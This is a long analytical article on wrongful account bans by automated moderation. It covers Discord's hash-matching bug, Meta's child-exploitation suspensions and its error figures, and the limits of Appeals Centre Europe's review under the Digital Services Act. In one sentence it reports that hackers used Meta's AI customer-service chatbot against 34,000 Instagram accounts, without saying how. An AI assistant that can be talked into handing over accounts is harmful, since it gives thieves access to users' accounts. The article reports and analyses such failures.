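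Even if the bug began on 1 May, it had been affecting nearly 130 accounts a day before that weekend, slightly more than the 100 or so a day over the weekend. So the problem wasn't getting worse when Discord acknowledged it. It had probably just become easier for users to spot. People who had all posted grids could compare their bans and see the pattern, whereas someone who lost an account over another harmless picture had little reason to connect it with anyone else's ban.

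If Discord's thread is accurate, reviewers examined the images and correctly judged them harmless, but this had no effect on the bans. Other accounts blame the reviewers or say there weren't any. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that the flags bypassed human review. Windows Central's writer found it hard to imagine a reviewer deciding that a *Minecraft* inventory deserved a ban.

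For about two months, Discord's reviewers could not change the outcome of these cases, and they may not have known it. A banned user who appealed would have been arguing for a conclusion that Discord's own staff had already reached.

Either fault alone would have done less harm. If only the matching had failed, about 8,400 users, or about 1 in 24,000 of Discord's monthly users, would have been unable to upload images until someone checked. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends this kind of human check as a safeguard against hash collisions. If only the bug had existed, the bans would have fallen on people who really had uploaded listed material. Discord permanently bans users for sharing child sexual abuse material anyway, so they would only have lost their accounts slightly sooner.

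This may also explain why nobody at Discord noticed the fault for so long. An engineer who looked at confirmed offenders would have found them correctly banned. The fault was visible only among users whom reviewers had cleared, and a moderation team has less reason to look at those users again.

### Checks that would have caught it

The most direct check is to search every day for accounts that are still banned over cases reviewers closed as harmless. There should be none. At nearly 130 wrongful bans a day, this would probably have exposed the bug within a day or two of the first cleared cases. Nobody would have needed to look at an image again or understand why the software had matched it.

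Discord could also have looked for automatic bans issued before a reviewer's decision. Its policy was to review flagged content first, so such a ban would have indicated a problem even while the case was still open. In the 2023 post, Discord promised staff review only for images that weren't an exact PhotoDNA match, so the check might need to exclude exact matches.

Better still, engineers could test the whole process before releasing new software. They could add the hash of a harmless picture to a test list, upload the picture from a test account and have a reviewer clear it. The test would pass if the account lost only its ability to upload and regained it once the picture was cleared. An ordinary test of the matching software would have missed this bug, because it would have ended when the picture was flagged.

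Appeals are a slower check because they depend on users, who may give up or not know how to appeal. But an appeal from someone whose file is already marked "cleared" should immediately alert the company to a fault. Discord hasn't said how many of the 8,400 appealed or what answers they got.

None of these checks would have fixed the matching. To fix it, Discord would need to record which database entry triggered each false match. If reviewers keep clearing uploads that match the same entry, the company can remove that entry or require a closer match to it. Discord told the senators in 2024 that before using a new hash database, it makes sure a high percentage of the hashes come from real violations. A database can pass that test and still contain an entry that chessboards happen to match, so the company would need to keep checking for false matches as users upload new images.

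Discord said it had restored every affected account and was working on unspecified better safeguards. According to Windows Central, X users disputed that every account had been restored in a community note, a correction they can attach to a post. Discord invited anyone who still had a problem to reply to its thread. After an earlier wave of mistaken bans connected with the game *Marvel Rivals*, the company gave affected users three months of its paid Nitro subscription, according to an employee quoted in Keverenge's *discord apologizes for mass bans offers nitro as compensation*. In the July thread, Discord apologized but offered no compensation, although some of the users banned this time had been locked out for weeks after its staff had cleared them.

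## Meta: the account bans of 2025 and 2026

Discord eventually told its users what had gone wrong, but Meta has explained much less about its suspensions, which large numbers of Facebook and Instagram users complained about in 2025. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation. Some later got an apology, so at least some of the accusations were wrong, but nobody outside Meta knows what share.

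### Two routes to permanent disablement

Meta disables an account for accumulated strikes or for a single violation it considers egregious. The Oversight Board questioned Meta about both routes, and its June 2026 decision describes them most fully.

When Meta removes a post, it may also record a strike, depending on the severity of the violation and the context. For most violations it doesn't count posts more than 90 days old, and for more severe ones the limit is four years. A first strike usually brings only a warning. Later strikes bring restrictions, and each strike expires after a year. Meta disables an account that reaches a certain number of standard strikes, or a separate number of severe ones.

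Users would struggle to work out which penalties they face. Meta says on one page that a user may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes, but on another it gives the number as ten. The second page lists restrictions that apply only to Facebook, although Meta counts strikes on Instagram too. Meta told the Board that it never temporarily suspends an Instagram account for breaking its rules. It only blocks the account from livestreaming for a time, which doesn't affect users with fewer than 1,000 followers because Instagram doesn't offer them livestreaming.

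Under the second route, Meta bypasses the strikes and decides case by case, looking at factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". Its examples of such cases include child sexual exploitation, threats to someone's safety, dealing in high-risk drugs and human exploitation. The Board found these factors so open-ended that two reviewers could reach different outcomes on the same account. It also found it hard to tell an "egregious" violation from one that earns a "severe" strike.

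In the case before the Board, the account's owner had broken several policies in the year before Meta disabled his account. One was the policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, yet he kept the account at the time. That policy covers a wide range of material, so his violations of it may have been mild. But other users have lost accounts under the same policy without learning what they had supposedly posted. If Meta names only the policy, users can't tell whether they are accused of something fairly minor or something monstrous.

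A mistake also does more damage on the second, "one and done" route, where the first one is enough for a ban. Suppose an innocent user on the first route has a 1 in 100 chance of getting each strike by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting five would be 1 in 10 billion. Real mistakes aren't independent, because someone who often posts pictures that are easily misclassified will get strikes repeatedly, but that person would at least get warnings and could contest the early strikes.

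### Accused of child sexual exploitation

Natalia, a nurse in a pediatric intensive care unit in California, lost her Instagram account on 2 July. The notice, quoted in a Channel 7 report collected by the AI Incident Database, said "your account, or activity on it" didn't follow Meta's standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity. That wording could cover a photo, a private message, a "like" or something a hacker did. Meta also disabled her boyfriend's account.

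In June 2025, Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, posted a video of herself with her daughter. Meta then permanently disabled the business account she had built over nine years. She appealed within minutes, and Meta rejected the appeal. According to ABC News reporting retold by SmarterArticles, Meta restored the account only after the broadcaster contacted the company, and told her, "We're sorry that we've got this wrong". Archer was sure that no person had reviewed her appeal, because a person would have seen that she wasn't exploiting anyone.

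A human moderator may review an appeal and still get it wrong, as happened to a former teacher in London whom the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* calls Ryan. Instagram banned him in May 2025, accusing him of child sexual exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and concluded that he had broken the policy. At the end of July, Instagram restored his account and told him by email that he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked Meta's press office about him, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time. He got his Facebook account back two days later but was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published his story.

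Ryan's case casts doubt on whether human review would solve the problem, because the moderator was wrong by Meta's later account. Meta hasn't explained the second ban either. Perhaps Meta restored the account but left whatever had raised the first flag on record, and the account was flagged again.

The BBC also spoke to "Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas who lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks. She suspected the cause was either a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, or the videos she sent to her younger sister from the account. She thought she and her friend looked a little younger in the picture. Proof of her friend's age should have cleared her if the picture was the trigger, but if it was the contact with a minor, she would have needed to show that the girl was her sister. Meta didn't tell her which post or behaviour it objected to, so she could only guess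 at what to prove. It restored the account, without explanation, about seven hours after the BBC raised her case.

Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the community group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, over alleged child exploitation material. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, relays a New York Times report that hackers had seized the accounts. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but none of this worked until the newspaper intervened. She lacked the best evidence of who had posted the material, because the login records belong to Meta.

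*Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) reports that Meta accused a pigeon rescue group of child sexual exploitation and banned its account, which had more than 60,000 followers. The group used the account to find adopters and medical help for birds.

When Meta disables an account, it often disables others that it believes belong to the same person, so one error can spread. One anonymous commenter told the Oversight Board that Facebook had suspended them over an old post wrongly flagged as child sexual exploitation. After they appealed, Facebook restored the account and the post and confirmed that there had been no violation, but their linked Instagram account stayed disabled. Instagram gave them no way to appeal, even though support agents insisted that only the user could start an appeal.

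Nobody has verified this comment, but the fault it describes is easy to understand. Disabling linked accounts stops a dangerous person from carrying on from another account, but there is no reason to keep those accounts disabled once Meta has found that the person did nothing wrong. Meta could look for accounts it disabled only because they were linked to one it has since restored, much as Discord could have looked for banned users whom its reviewers had cleared.

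Several of these users, including Ryan, feared that the police would come. The fear was plausible, since Meta sent NCMEC more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). But there is no sign that Meta reported Ryan or Lucia, and neither could tell from the notice whether it had.

### Why the complaints don't give an error rate

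More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans. A petition accusing Meta of wrongly disabling accounts had about 25,500 signatures in early July 2025, over 36,000 when the BBC reported on it, and more than 60,000 by July 2026, according to Constantin.

The number of petition signatures is not a count of mistakes, because a signature doesn't establish that Meta disabled the signer's account, let alone wrongly. Some people sign out of sympathy, and people who did exploit children have every reason to blame the AI. Many innocent users will also have given up without hearing of the petition. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, states as fact that Meta wrongly suspended thousands of accounts. That may be true, and may even be an understatement, but the signatures don't establish it.

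Restored accounts are better evidence of wrongful bans, because Meta reversed its decision after checking its own records again. They still can't be used to estimate the overall rate of wrongful bans, because journalists pick people who have a plausible story and are willing to talk about a humiliating accusation. A restoration also isn't always an admission of error. Lucia got no explanation, and a company might restore an account just to stop a reporter's questions.

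The petition alone cannot establish an error rate, mainly because the rate depends on which disabled accounts are counted. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, says in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for entirely legitimate reasons. If all 60,000 signers had wrongly lost an account in a year when Meta disabled one billion, only 0.006% of the decisions would have been mistakes. But a huge share of those accounts are probably fakes that no real person misses. If Meta had disabled 600,000 accounts for child sexual exploitation and all of the signers were wrongly among them, the error rate for that category would be 10%.

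Claims of political bias are also hard to test. In October 2026, Meta apologised for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that bans often hit queer and progressive accounts and that critics accuse Meta of censorship. This pattern could come from bias in the software, waves of malicious reports by opponents, or differences in which victims get press attention. To distinguish these causes, researchers would need to compare wrongful suspensions across groups of similar accounts, but Meta doesn't publish the data.

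### Meta's answer, and the figures it publishes

In June 2025, after hobby and parenting groups received violation notices, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone acknowledged "a technical error that impacted some Facebook Groups". According to the BBC, Meta denied any wider problem on Facebook or Instagram and didn't comment on the individual cases it kept reversing. Meta gave slightly more explanation in South Korea, where lawmaker Minhee Choi relayed a statement from Meta Korea that the company was conducting a global crackdown on sexual material involving minors, as quoted in BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*. South Korea's communications regulator asked Meta for a written clarification, and Meta Korea apologised for the "frustration".

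The denial seems at odds with what Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had written that January. He thought that one or two in every ten content removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, and conceded that too many people were ending up in "Facebook jail". Both statements can be true, because Meta may have meant only that mistakes outside Groups were running at their normal rate in 2025. But Kaplan's estimate suggests that the normal rate may itself have been high.

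By 2026 Meta was defending its newer software. Spokesman Daniel Roberts told The New York Times that the new tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* mentions early tests in which error rates fell by over 60%. The 13% and 60% figures may cover different tasks, and without the starting error rates, neither shows how many mistakes remain. If staff wrongly disabled 100 accounts, software that made 13% fewer mistakes would still wrongly disable 87. Blaming the older tools explains the original bans but not why appeals failed to correct them.

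On Instagram, precision has improved from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025, when Meta first published such figures, to 92% in the latest ones. But Meta disclosed that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" late in 2025. It did not say how long the period lasted or how many people lost accounts.

But Meta calculates its precision figures per item of content, not per account, so nobody can use them to work out how often it wrongly disables accounts.

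Each figure is a global average over many policies, so it may not hold for any one of them. Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in the first half of 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). At the Facebook average of 91%, about 3 million of those actions would have been mistakes, compared with about 33,000 at 99.9%. Either estimate could be far from the truth, and one account may be responsible for many items. But even 33,000 mistakes would be serious, since someone can lose an account over a single one.

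The average also gives every item the same weight, so a wrongly deleted comment that nobody had read counts as much as a photo that got a twenty-year-old account disabled. If Meta disabled an account because it was linked to another account, there may also be no removed post to include in the sample.

Finally, the measurement may miss the mistakes that users complain about. Meta may have two people label a sampled item, with a third to settle disagreements. This guards against carelessness, but if the labelers all misjudge the age of the women in a bikini picture, the mistake goes into the statistics as a correct removal.

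### What might move the threshold

Meta has good reasons to be aggressive about child safety. In July 2025 it announced that it had removed 635,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children, the BBC reported. Meta (2026) said in December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. Sextortion is blackmail with intimate images, and its victims include children.

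The totals in announcements like these include any accounts removed by mistake. A lower threshold for removal would raise the total, but a reader of the press release couldn't tell how many of the extra accounts belonged to innocent people. Meta may, however, have left its threshold unchanged and found more accounts because there were more offenders or because its detection had improved.

The BBC noticed that Meta had amended its child exploitation policy three times in 2025, all since 17 July. Those amendments can't explain Ryan's first ban, which came in May. They might be related to his reinstatement, but Meta hasn't said whether they are.

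Meta has reportedly been much more cautious about banning advertisers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the company banned them only when its systems estimated at least a 95% probability that they were committing fraud. If those estimates are accurate, advertisers scored at 90% would stay on the platform even though nine in ten of them are fraudsters.

A little decision theory shows what this threshold implies. Let *p* be the probability that the account is guilty, *M* the harm of missing a guilty account and *W* the harm of wrongly banning an innocent one. Banning does less expected harm than leaving the account alone when

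*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

A 95% threshold is right only if *W* is 19 times *M*, meaning that wrongly banning one honest advertiser is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. That is hard to defend if *M* includes the victims' losses, but easier to understand from the point of view of a company that advertisers pay.

For child exploitation, *M* could reasonably be larger than *W*. If missing an abuser were four times as bad as banning an innocent user, the formula would give a threshold of 20%, and four out of five accounts just above it would be innocent. The 20% is an example, not an estimate of Meta's actual threshold. The 95% figure doesn't establish that threshold either, because it concerns different users and a different offence, where mistakes do different harm. The 635,000 removals are consistent with either a strict or a lax threshold.

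The formula also allows for only two options, banning and doing nothing. If the software could send an account to a reviewer or pause its messages to minors, a 20% threshold would look sensible, because an innocent user who crossed it would suffer little harm. The threshold is much harder to justify when the account is permanently disabled and an appeal may not work.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

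Before 2026, the Oversight Board could reverse Meta's decisions about individual posts but not about whole accounts. As a pilot for reviewing account bans, Meta referred the case of the man who had threatened a journalist. The Board agreed with Meta's decision to disable his account because of the threats.

Meta had been slow to find the threatening posts, even after the journalist's contacts at the company passed on her complaint. After a first review, it removed only a post that called her a sexual slur. A second review found the threats, and Meta disabled the account and others linked to the same man. The Board observed that a user without her connections would have had no recourse, and wrongly banned users also say they have no recourse without connections at Meta.

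Meta had already restricted the man's account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction stopped him from livestreaming, but he made his threats in ordinary posts. The Board suggested a penalty that fits the behaviour better, such as making the account read-only for a time. For egregious violations with mitigating circumstances, it thought a long but temporary suspension might be fairer than permanently disabling the account. Intermediate penalties would also help innocent users, who would lose less while contesting a mistake.

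However, the case is a weak test of wrongful bans, because Meta chose it and the man was plainly guilty. The Board learned about false accusations from the public comments, and it had no opportunity to examine the file of somebody like Archer to see what had raised the flag and what the reviewer had looked at. It said that upholding this ban was not a blanket endorsement of how Meta handles accounts.

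Its principles would still address much of what went wrong in the other cases. Users should be able to give written reasons when they appeal, and to see their record and Meta's reasons even after losing the account. Platforms should prioritize human review in edge cases, especially for "one and done" violations. The Board also wants platforms to publish account totals. These would supply the missing denominator for the error rate, but finding the rate would also require checking a sample of the decisions.

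The Board's text explicitly says that these are principles, not formal recommendations. Arab News' *Meta ‘supreme court’ calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) wrongly says the Board "made the recommendations", and MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* also refers to recommendations, while Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* gets it right. The distinction matters because Meta must respond to a formal recommendation within 60 days, even though it doesn't have to follow it, and no such deadline applies to the principles.

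Meta had said in January, on its page about the Oversight Board case, that it would implement the decision. Because the Board upheld the ban, that commits Meta to very little. Wrongly banned users still can't take their own cases to the Board, which has no mandate to accept them. Perez reports that a public relations professional who says they were falsely accused of child exploitation filed a case anyway.

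### Support from an AI assistant

McConnell credits Meta with already working on some of these problems and points to the AI support assistant it launched on its apps in 2026. The assistant is available around the clock to help with forgotten passwords and profile settings, and it can show users why Meta took down their content, how to appeal and what happens next. A specific reason would have been a real improvement for someone in Lucia's position.

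The assistant can't explain Meta's rules reliably if the rules are inconsistent. Meta's pages give two different numbers of strikes that lead to a 30-day restriction, five and ten, so the assistant could accurately cite a page for either answer. The Oversight Board thought assistants might help users understand the rules, but wanted Meta to make sure their answers matched its policies.

The AI assistant replied to Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who lost her accounts in September 2026, but couldn't solve her problem. She paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription Meta had launched with a promise of direct access to account support. According to CBC News reporting retold by SmarterArticles, she got another chatbot, which closed her ticket because she had "reached her limit of support interactions". When The Canadian Press asked Meta about her, the company pointed to a blog post that included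 its March announcement of the assistant.

Ault suspected that someone had tried to hack her. She had found suspicious login attempts from shortly before the ban, and Meta's records connected her phone number with someone in India. She may be wrong, but someone with access to the login history could have checked her claim.

It isn't clear how much software influences appeal decisions. Constantin writes that Meta announced in March that it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and that it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work. This could still fit Meta's assurance that people make the final decision on these appeals, if software does most of the reviewing and a person approves the result.

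Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers, appealed in March after Meta flagged her accounts for fraud and deception. Meta rejected the appeal a week later and told her she could not request another review. The reply gave her no way to tell whether a person had looked at the case, though a week was long enough for someone to have done so.

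Meta has a good reason not to let a chatbot restore accounts on its own. In May 2026, hackers used its AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. If a locked-out owner can persuade the assistant to restore an account, a thief can too. It would be safer for the assistant to collect evidence, such as identity documents and a description of any suspicious logins, and pass it to an employee who can reverse the ban. Rodney sent Meta her identity documents without such an assistant, and she still needed a newspaper's help to get her accounts back.

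## Appeals Centre Europe: outside review without the evidence

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's main law on online platforms, lets suspended users in the EU ask an independent body to review the platform's decision. Most users elsewhere lack this right. Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit in Dublin, has ruled in favour of thousands of suspended users under this law, almost always without seeing the alleged violations.

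### Three remedies in the Digital Services Act

Article 17 requires platforms to give suspended users a clear and specific statement of reasons. Meta told the German news site netzpolitik.org that it does so, but Stroebele Romero reports that the company often tells users only that they broke a guideline, without saying which one.

The user can then complain to the platform under Article 20. If the complaint shows that the user's conduct didn't warrant the suspension, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Either way, the platform must explain its decision and tell the user about outside review. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

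That wording doesn't clearly promise that a person will examine each file. A company might argue that it complies if an employee approves a refusal that software recommended, and the user couldn't tell the difference. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found in May 2026 that he had lost two Instagram accounts because Meta had disabled the Facebook account linked to them. When he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that his documents were under review, though he hadn't submitted any. Netzpolitik.org asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals but got no answer.

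Finally, under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to a certified outside body. There are eleven, all currently free to users, and the platform pays the costs whether it wins or loses, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their rulings. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that a ruling is best understood as advice.

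Lawmakers had a stronger model available. In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory game that imitated content moderation, and found that platforms' decisions became more accurate when users could take disputes to an outside body whose rulings were binding. Users paid a fee to complain. If they won, the platform reimbursed them and also paid the body. These rules made platforms pay for their mistakes and gave users a reason not to bring hopeless complaints.

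The final law made rulings advisory because experts and policymakers feared that binding rulings would privatise the courts. It allows a small user fee, but users can choose which dispute body hears their case, and competition between these bodies has driven the fee to zero. A platform now pays for a dispute even if its decision was right, so it has much less financial incentive to be accurate than it had in the game.

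Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the system rewards quantity over quality. Their experience comes from coordinating a working group of platforms, which would benefit from having fewer disputes to pay for. Charging users a fee would also deter some innocent people who had just lost their income along with their account. More importantly for suspensions, it wouldn't make platforms hand over any evidence.

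### How the Centre handles a dispute

Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board. Unlike the Board, it accepts cases directly from suspended users. Ireland's media regulator certified it, and it charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides. It took its first disputes in November 2024 and added account suspensions to the cases it accepts in June 2025.

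Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* describes how the Centre handles disputes. The user fills in a short form, and staff check that the dispute is within the Centre's scope and that they have enough information. They then ask the platform for the disputed content, which for a suspension is the account's last post that supposedly broke the rules. If the platform sends it, reviewers decide whether the platform correctly applied its own policies, taking human rights into account. They send the ruling to both sides.

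If the platform sends no evidence within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. When the dispute is about a harmful post that a platform left up, reviewers may still be able to judge the post by opening the user's link. A suspended account is usually no longer online, so reviewers depend on the platform for evidence.

The process can work when the platform sends the evidence. In March 2025 a Romanian user challenged TikTok's suspension of their account for hate speech. TikTok sent the video in May, and the reviewers found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok reinstated the account. A Dutch user lost a similar dispute submitted that June because the post TikTok sent praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

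Both disputes were about whether one post broke one rule. Reviewing a single post isn't always enough to judge a suspension. If an account has several strikes, the last post may have broken the rules while an earlier strike was a mistake. A reviewer who sees only the last post would uphold the suspension and miss the mistake.

The Centre took an average of 65 days to issue a decision in the year to March 2026. That is a long wait for someone who earns a living through their account, and the platform can ignore the ruling.

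### Five thousand wins by default

By the end of March 2026, users had sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 were eligible. The Centre decided fewer than 150 after seeing the relevant content, and it found for the user in about 35% of those.

Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram suspensions, or about 2%. Across all types of dispute, 72% of the Centre's decisions that year (7,378) were default decisions. The report's other totals imply that about 5,000 of the default decisions concerned suspensions.

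| Type of dispute | Decided on the content | Share decided for the user | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left up a harmful post | about 2,160 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform removed a post | about 590 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform suspended an account | about 130 | 35% | about 5,000 |
| All | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Default decisions make sense because without them a platform could stall any dispute forever by staying silent. But they are based on the platform's failure to send the content. Nobody has examined whether the user broke the rules, so someone who had threatened a journalist would win as easily as someone who had posted a holiday photo.

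Meta sends the content so rarely that its failure to do so is almost no evidence that a particular user was wrongly suspended. Suppose that half of 4,600 suspensions were wrong, and that Meta sent the content in 100 cases, all of them ones in which it was right. Even with this pattern, which would make sending nothing most suspicious, 2,300 of the remaining 4,500 suspensions would be wrong. Learning that Meta had sent nothing would therefore raise the probability of a mistake only from 50% to 51%.

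In its *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, Appeals Centre Europe said that it had overturned platforms' decisions in more than 90% of suspension cases, and that many of these were default decisions. The following year's report gave a rate of 35% for cases in which the Centre had seen the content. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that the platforms became more accurate, because the first figure counted default decisions as wins.

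A default decision also gives the user very little. It contains no finding for the platform to answer, and the platform doesn't have to restore the account. The Centre receives no consistent data on whether platforms carry out its rulings, so it can't say how many of the about 5,000 users got their accounts back. Every week it hears from frustrated users who feel the process has fallen short.

### What the overturn rates show

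The Centre's most quoted figure is its 59% overturn rate, the share of reviewed disputes it decided in the user's favour. About three quarters of those disputes were about posts that someone wanted removed, where an overturned decision means the platform had been too lenient. Suspensions made up less than 5% of the reviewed disputes and had the lowest overturn rate of the three types, so the 59% figure doesn't measure how often suspensions were mistaken.

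A BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline also misread one of these rates, reporting that 83% of potential hate speech on TikTok "was not taken down". The 83% is the share of reviewed disputes in which the Centre thought TikTok should have removed a post. Those posts reached the Centre because TikTok had left them up, so the figure doesn't include any hate speech that TikTok removed.

The 35% figure at least concerns account suspensions, but the sample is small. The report's chart shows 45 suspensions overturned and 87 upheld, or 34% overturned. If those 132 disputes were a random sample of all eligible ones, the true share of wrong suspensions could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 42%.

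The 132 decisions weren't a random sample, because platforms determined which cases the reviewers could see. TikTok accounted for 56 of them, although no more than about one in six eligible suspension disputes came from outside Meta's apps. The overturn rate also varied by platform, from 25% to 45%. Platforms may have found it easiest to send the content when a post had obviously broken a rule, which would make the 35% overturn rate too low for the disputes as a whole. Or they may have lost track of the worst offenders' posts after deleting them, which would make it too high.

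Without an assumption about the missing cases, the data are consistent with almost any error rate. With 5,000 eligible disputes, of which reviewers decided 45 for the user and 87 for the platform, the error rate would be about 1% if all the other suspensions were right and about 98% if they were all wrong. This range covers only people who brought an eligible dispute, not everyone who lost an account.

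In the 45 overturned decisions, the reviewers saw the post that the platform had supplied as the reason for the suspension and concluded that it didn't break the platform's rules. So platforms do suspend people over posts that their own policies allow, and sometimes don't notice the mistake until an outsider reviews it. We can't estimate from this sample how common this is.

More recent figures don't settle the matter. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), the Centre said it had received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and had overturned 74% of the decisions it could review. That rise doesn't necessarily mean platforms were making more mistakes, because the mix of cases had changed. The Centre began taking disputes about fraud in December 2025. According to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social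 media platforms failing to remove fraud*, it found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up potential scams. Those cases would raise the overall rate even if nothing had changed about suspensions.

### Why platforms don't send the content

The platforms' reasons for not sending the content are known mainly from the Centre, which is in dispute with them over this. It says platforms sometimes can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send something of little use instead, such as the short description on the user's profile. In other cases they have argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeatedly sharing content that may break the rules. The Centre says this is wrong. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often cite "operational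 limitations" (*Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*).

Some of these difficulties may be real. Most of the eligible suspensions were for alleged violations of platforms' account policies, rather than of rules on subjects such as nudity or fraud. If a platform suspended someone because of a suspicious login or a link to another banned account, there may be no offending post to send. The useful evidence would be the login history or the reason for the link, and a profile description or unrelated posts wouldn't help.

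This can't excuse a platform that doesn't know why it suspended somebody. Article 17 requires it to give the user specific reasons, so it should be able to give a reviewer the same reasons and any supporting evidence. If it can't find any record of the decision, its own staff probably couldn't have reviewed the user's complaint properly.

TikTok gave the BBC no on-the-record response, but said it engaged with the Centre through meetings and emails. YouTube said it was committed to working with bodies like the Centre and had agreed to share disputed content. But Appeals Centre Europe reports that between October 2025 and September 2026 it asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. It noticed "some improvement" from Meta on suspensions over the same period, but says users of all platforms still often can't get a meaningful outcome.

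Other dispute bodies have had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, draws on 2025 data from several of them and also finds that the system is less effective because platforms participate and share information only to a limited extent. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, a dispute body, so this view isn't entirely neutral either.

A platform has little to gain by cooperating in a single case. Sending the post may lead to a reasoned ruling that the platform made a mistake, while sending nothing leads to a default decision, which is easier to ignore because nobody has found that the suspension was wrong. The main pressure to cooperate comes from regulators, who could treat repeated silence as a breach of the duty to engage in good faith. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 6% of global revenue, as the law firm RPC notes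 in *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026). Hughes has not accused the platforms of systematically breaking the law, and says that is for regulators to decide.

### Cases the Centre doesn't accept

Many of the Meta users described earlier couldn't have used Appeals Centre Europe even if they had lived in the EU. Its report for the year to March 2026 lists child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright among the areas outside its scope. Users whom Meta accused of sharing abuse images therefore couldn't appeal there, nor could those who lost an account because a hacker had misused it.

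Accusations of child abuse are difficult to review because a reviewer would have to ask for images that may be illegal to possess, and couldn't know beforehand whether a file showed abuse or a child at the beach. But excluding these cases leaves out the people who face the most serious accusation.

The Centre's scope may since have widened. Irish Legal News reports that 29% of eligible disputes from Ireland in the year to September 2026 related to "child exploitation and abuse". That category could include disputes from people who wanted a platform to remove exploitative posts, so the figure doesn't establish that the Centre now reviews bans over abuse images.

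Another Irish body, Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), opened on 8 September and covers suspensions for illegal content. It could fill part of the gap if it accepts cases involving accusations of child abuse. Its reviewers would still need the platform to send them the evidence.

### What platforms publish about their own errors

The Act also requires platforms to publish data on their accuracy, including the possible error rates of automated moderation and how often they reverse a decision after a complaint. These figures could help fill the gap left by the default decisions, but public discussion of these reports has mostly been about volume and speed.

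The BBC, for example, cited two figures from TikTok's reports for the second half of 2025. TikTok removed 112 million pieces of content for breaking its terms of service, and it reviewed 88.7% of the 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech from EU users within 24 hours. A company could achieve both figures whether or not it made its decisions carefully.

Even a published error rate needs a definition of error. If a platform counts an automated decision as wrong only when it later reverses that decision, rejecting more complaints would make its software look more accurate. If the software suspended a thousand innocent people and the platform rejected all their complaints, the recorded error rate would be zero. A rise in upheld complaints is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the software was making more mistakes or that staff had become better at correcting them.

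An outside body could check these figures by examining a sample of suspensions that the platform had not chosen. The Centre can't do this while it depends on platforms for each file.

### The Commission's agreement with Meta

In October 2025, the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings against Meta. It objected, among other things, that users contesting a decision couldn't attach documents, such as proof that they owned a Facebook page.

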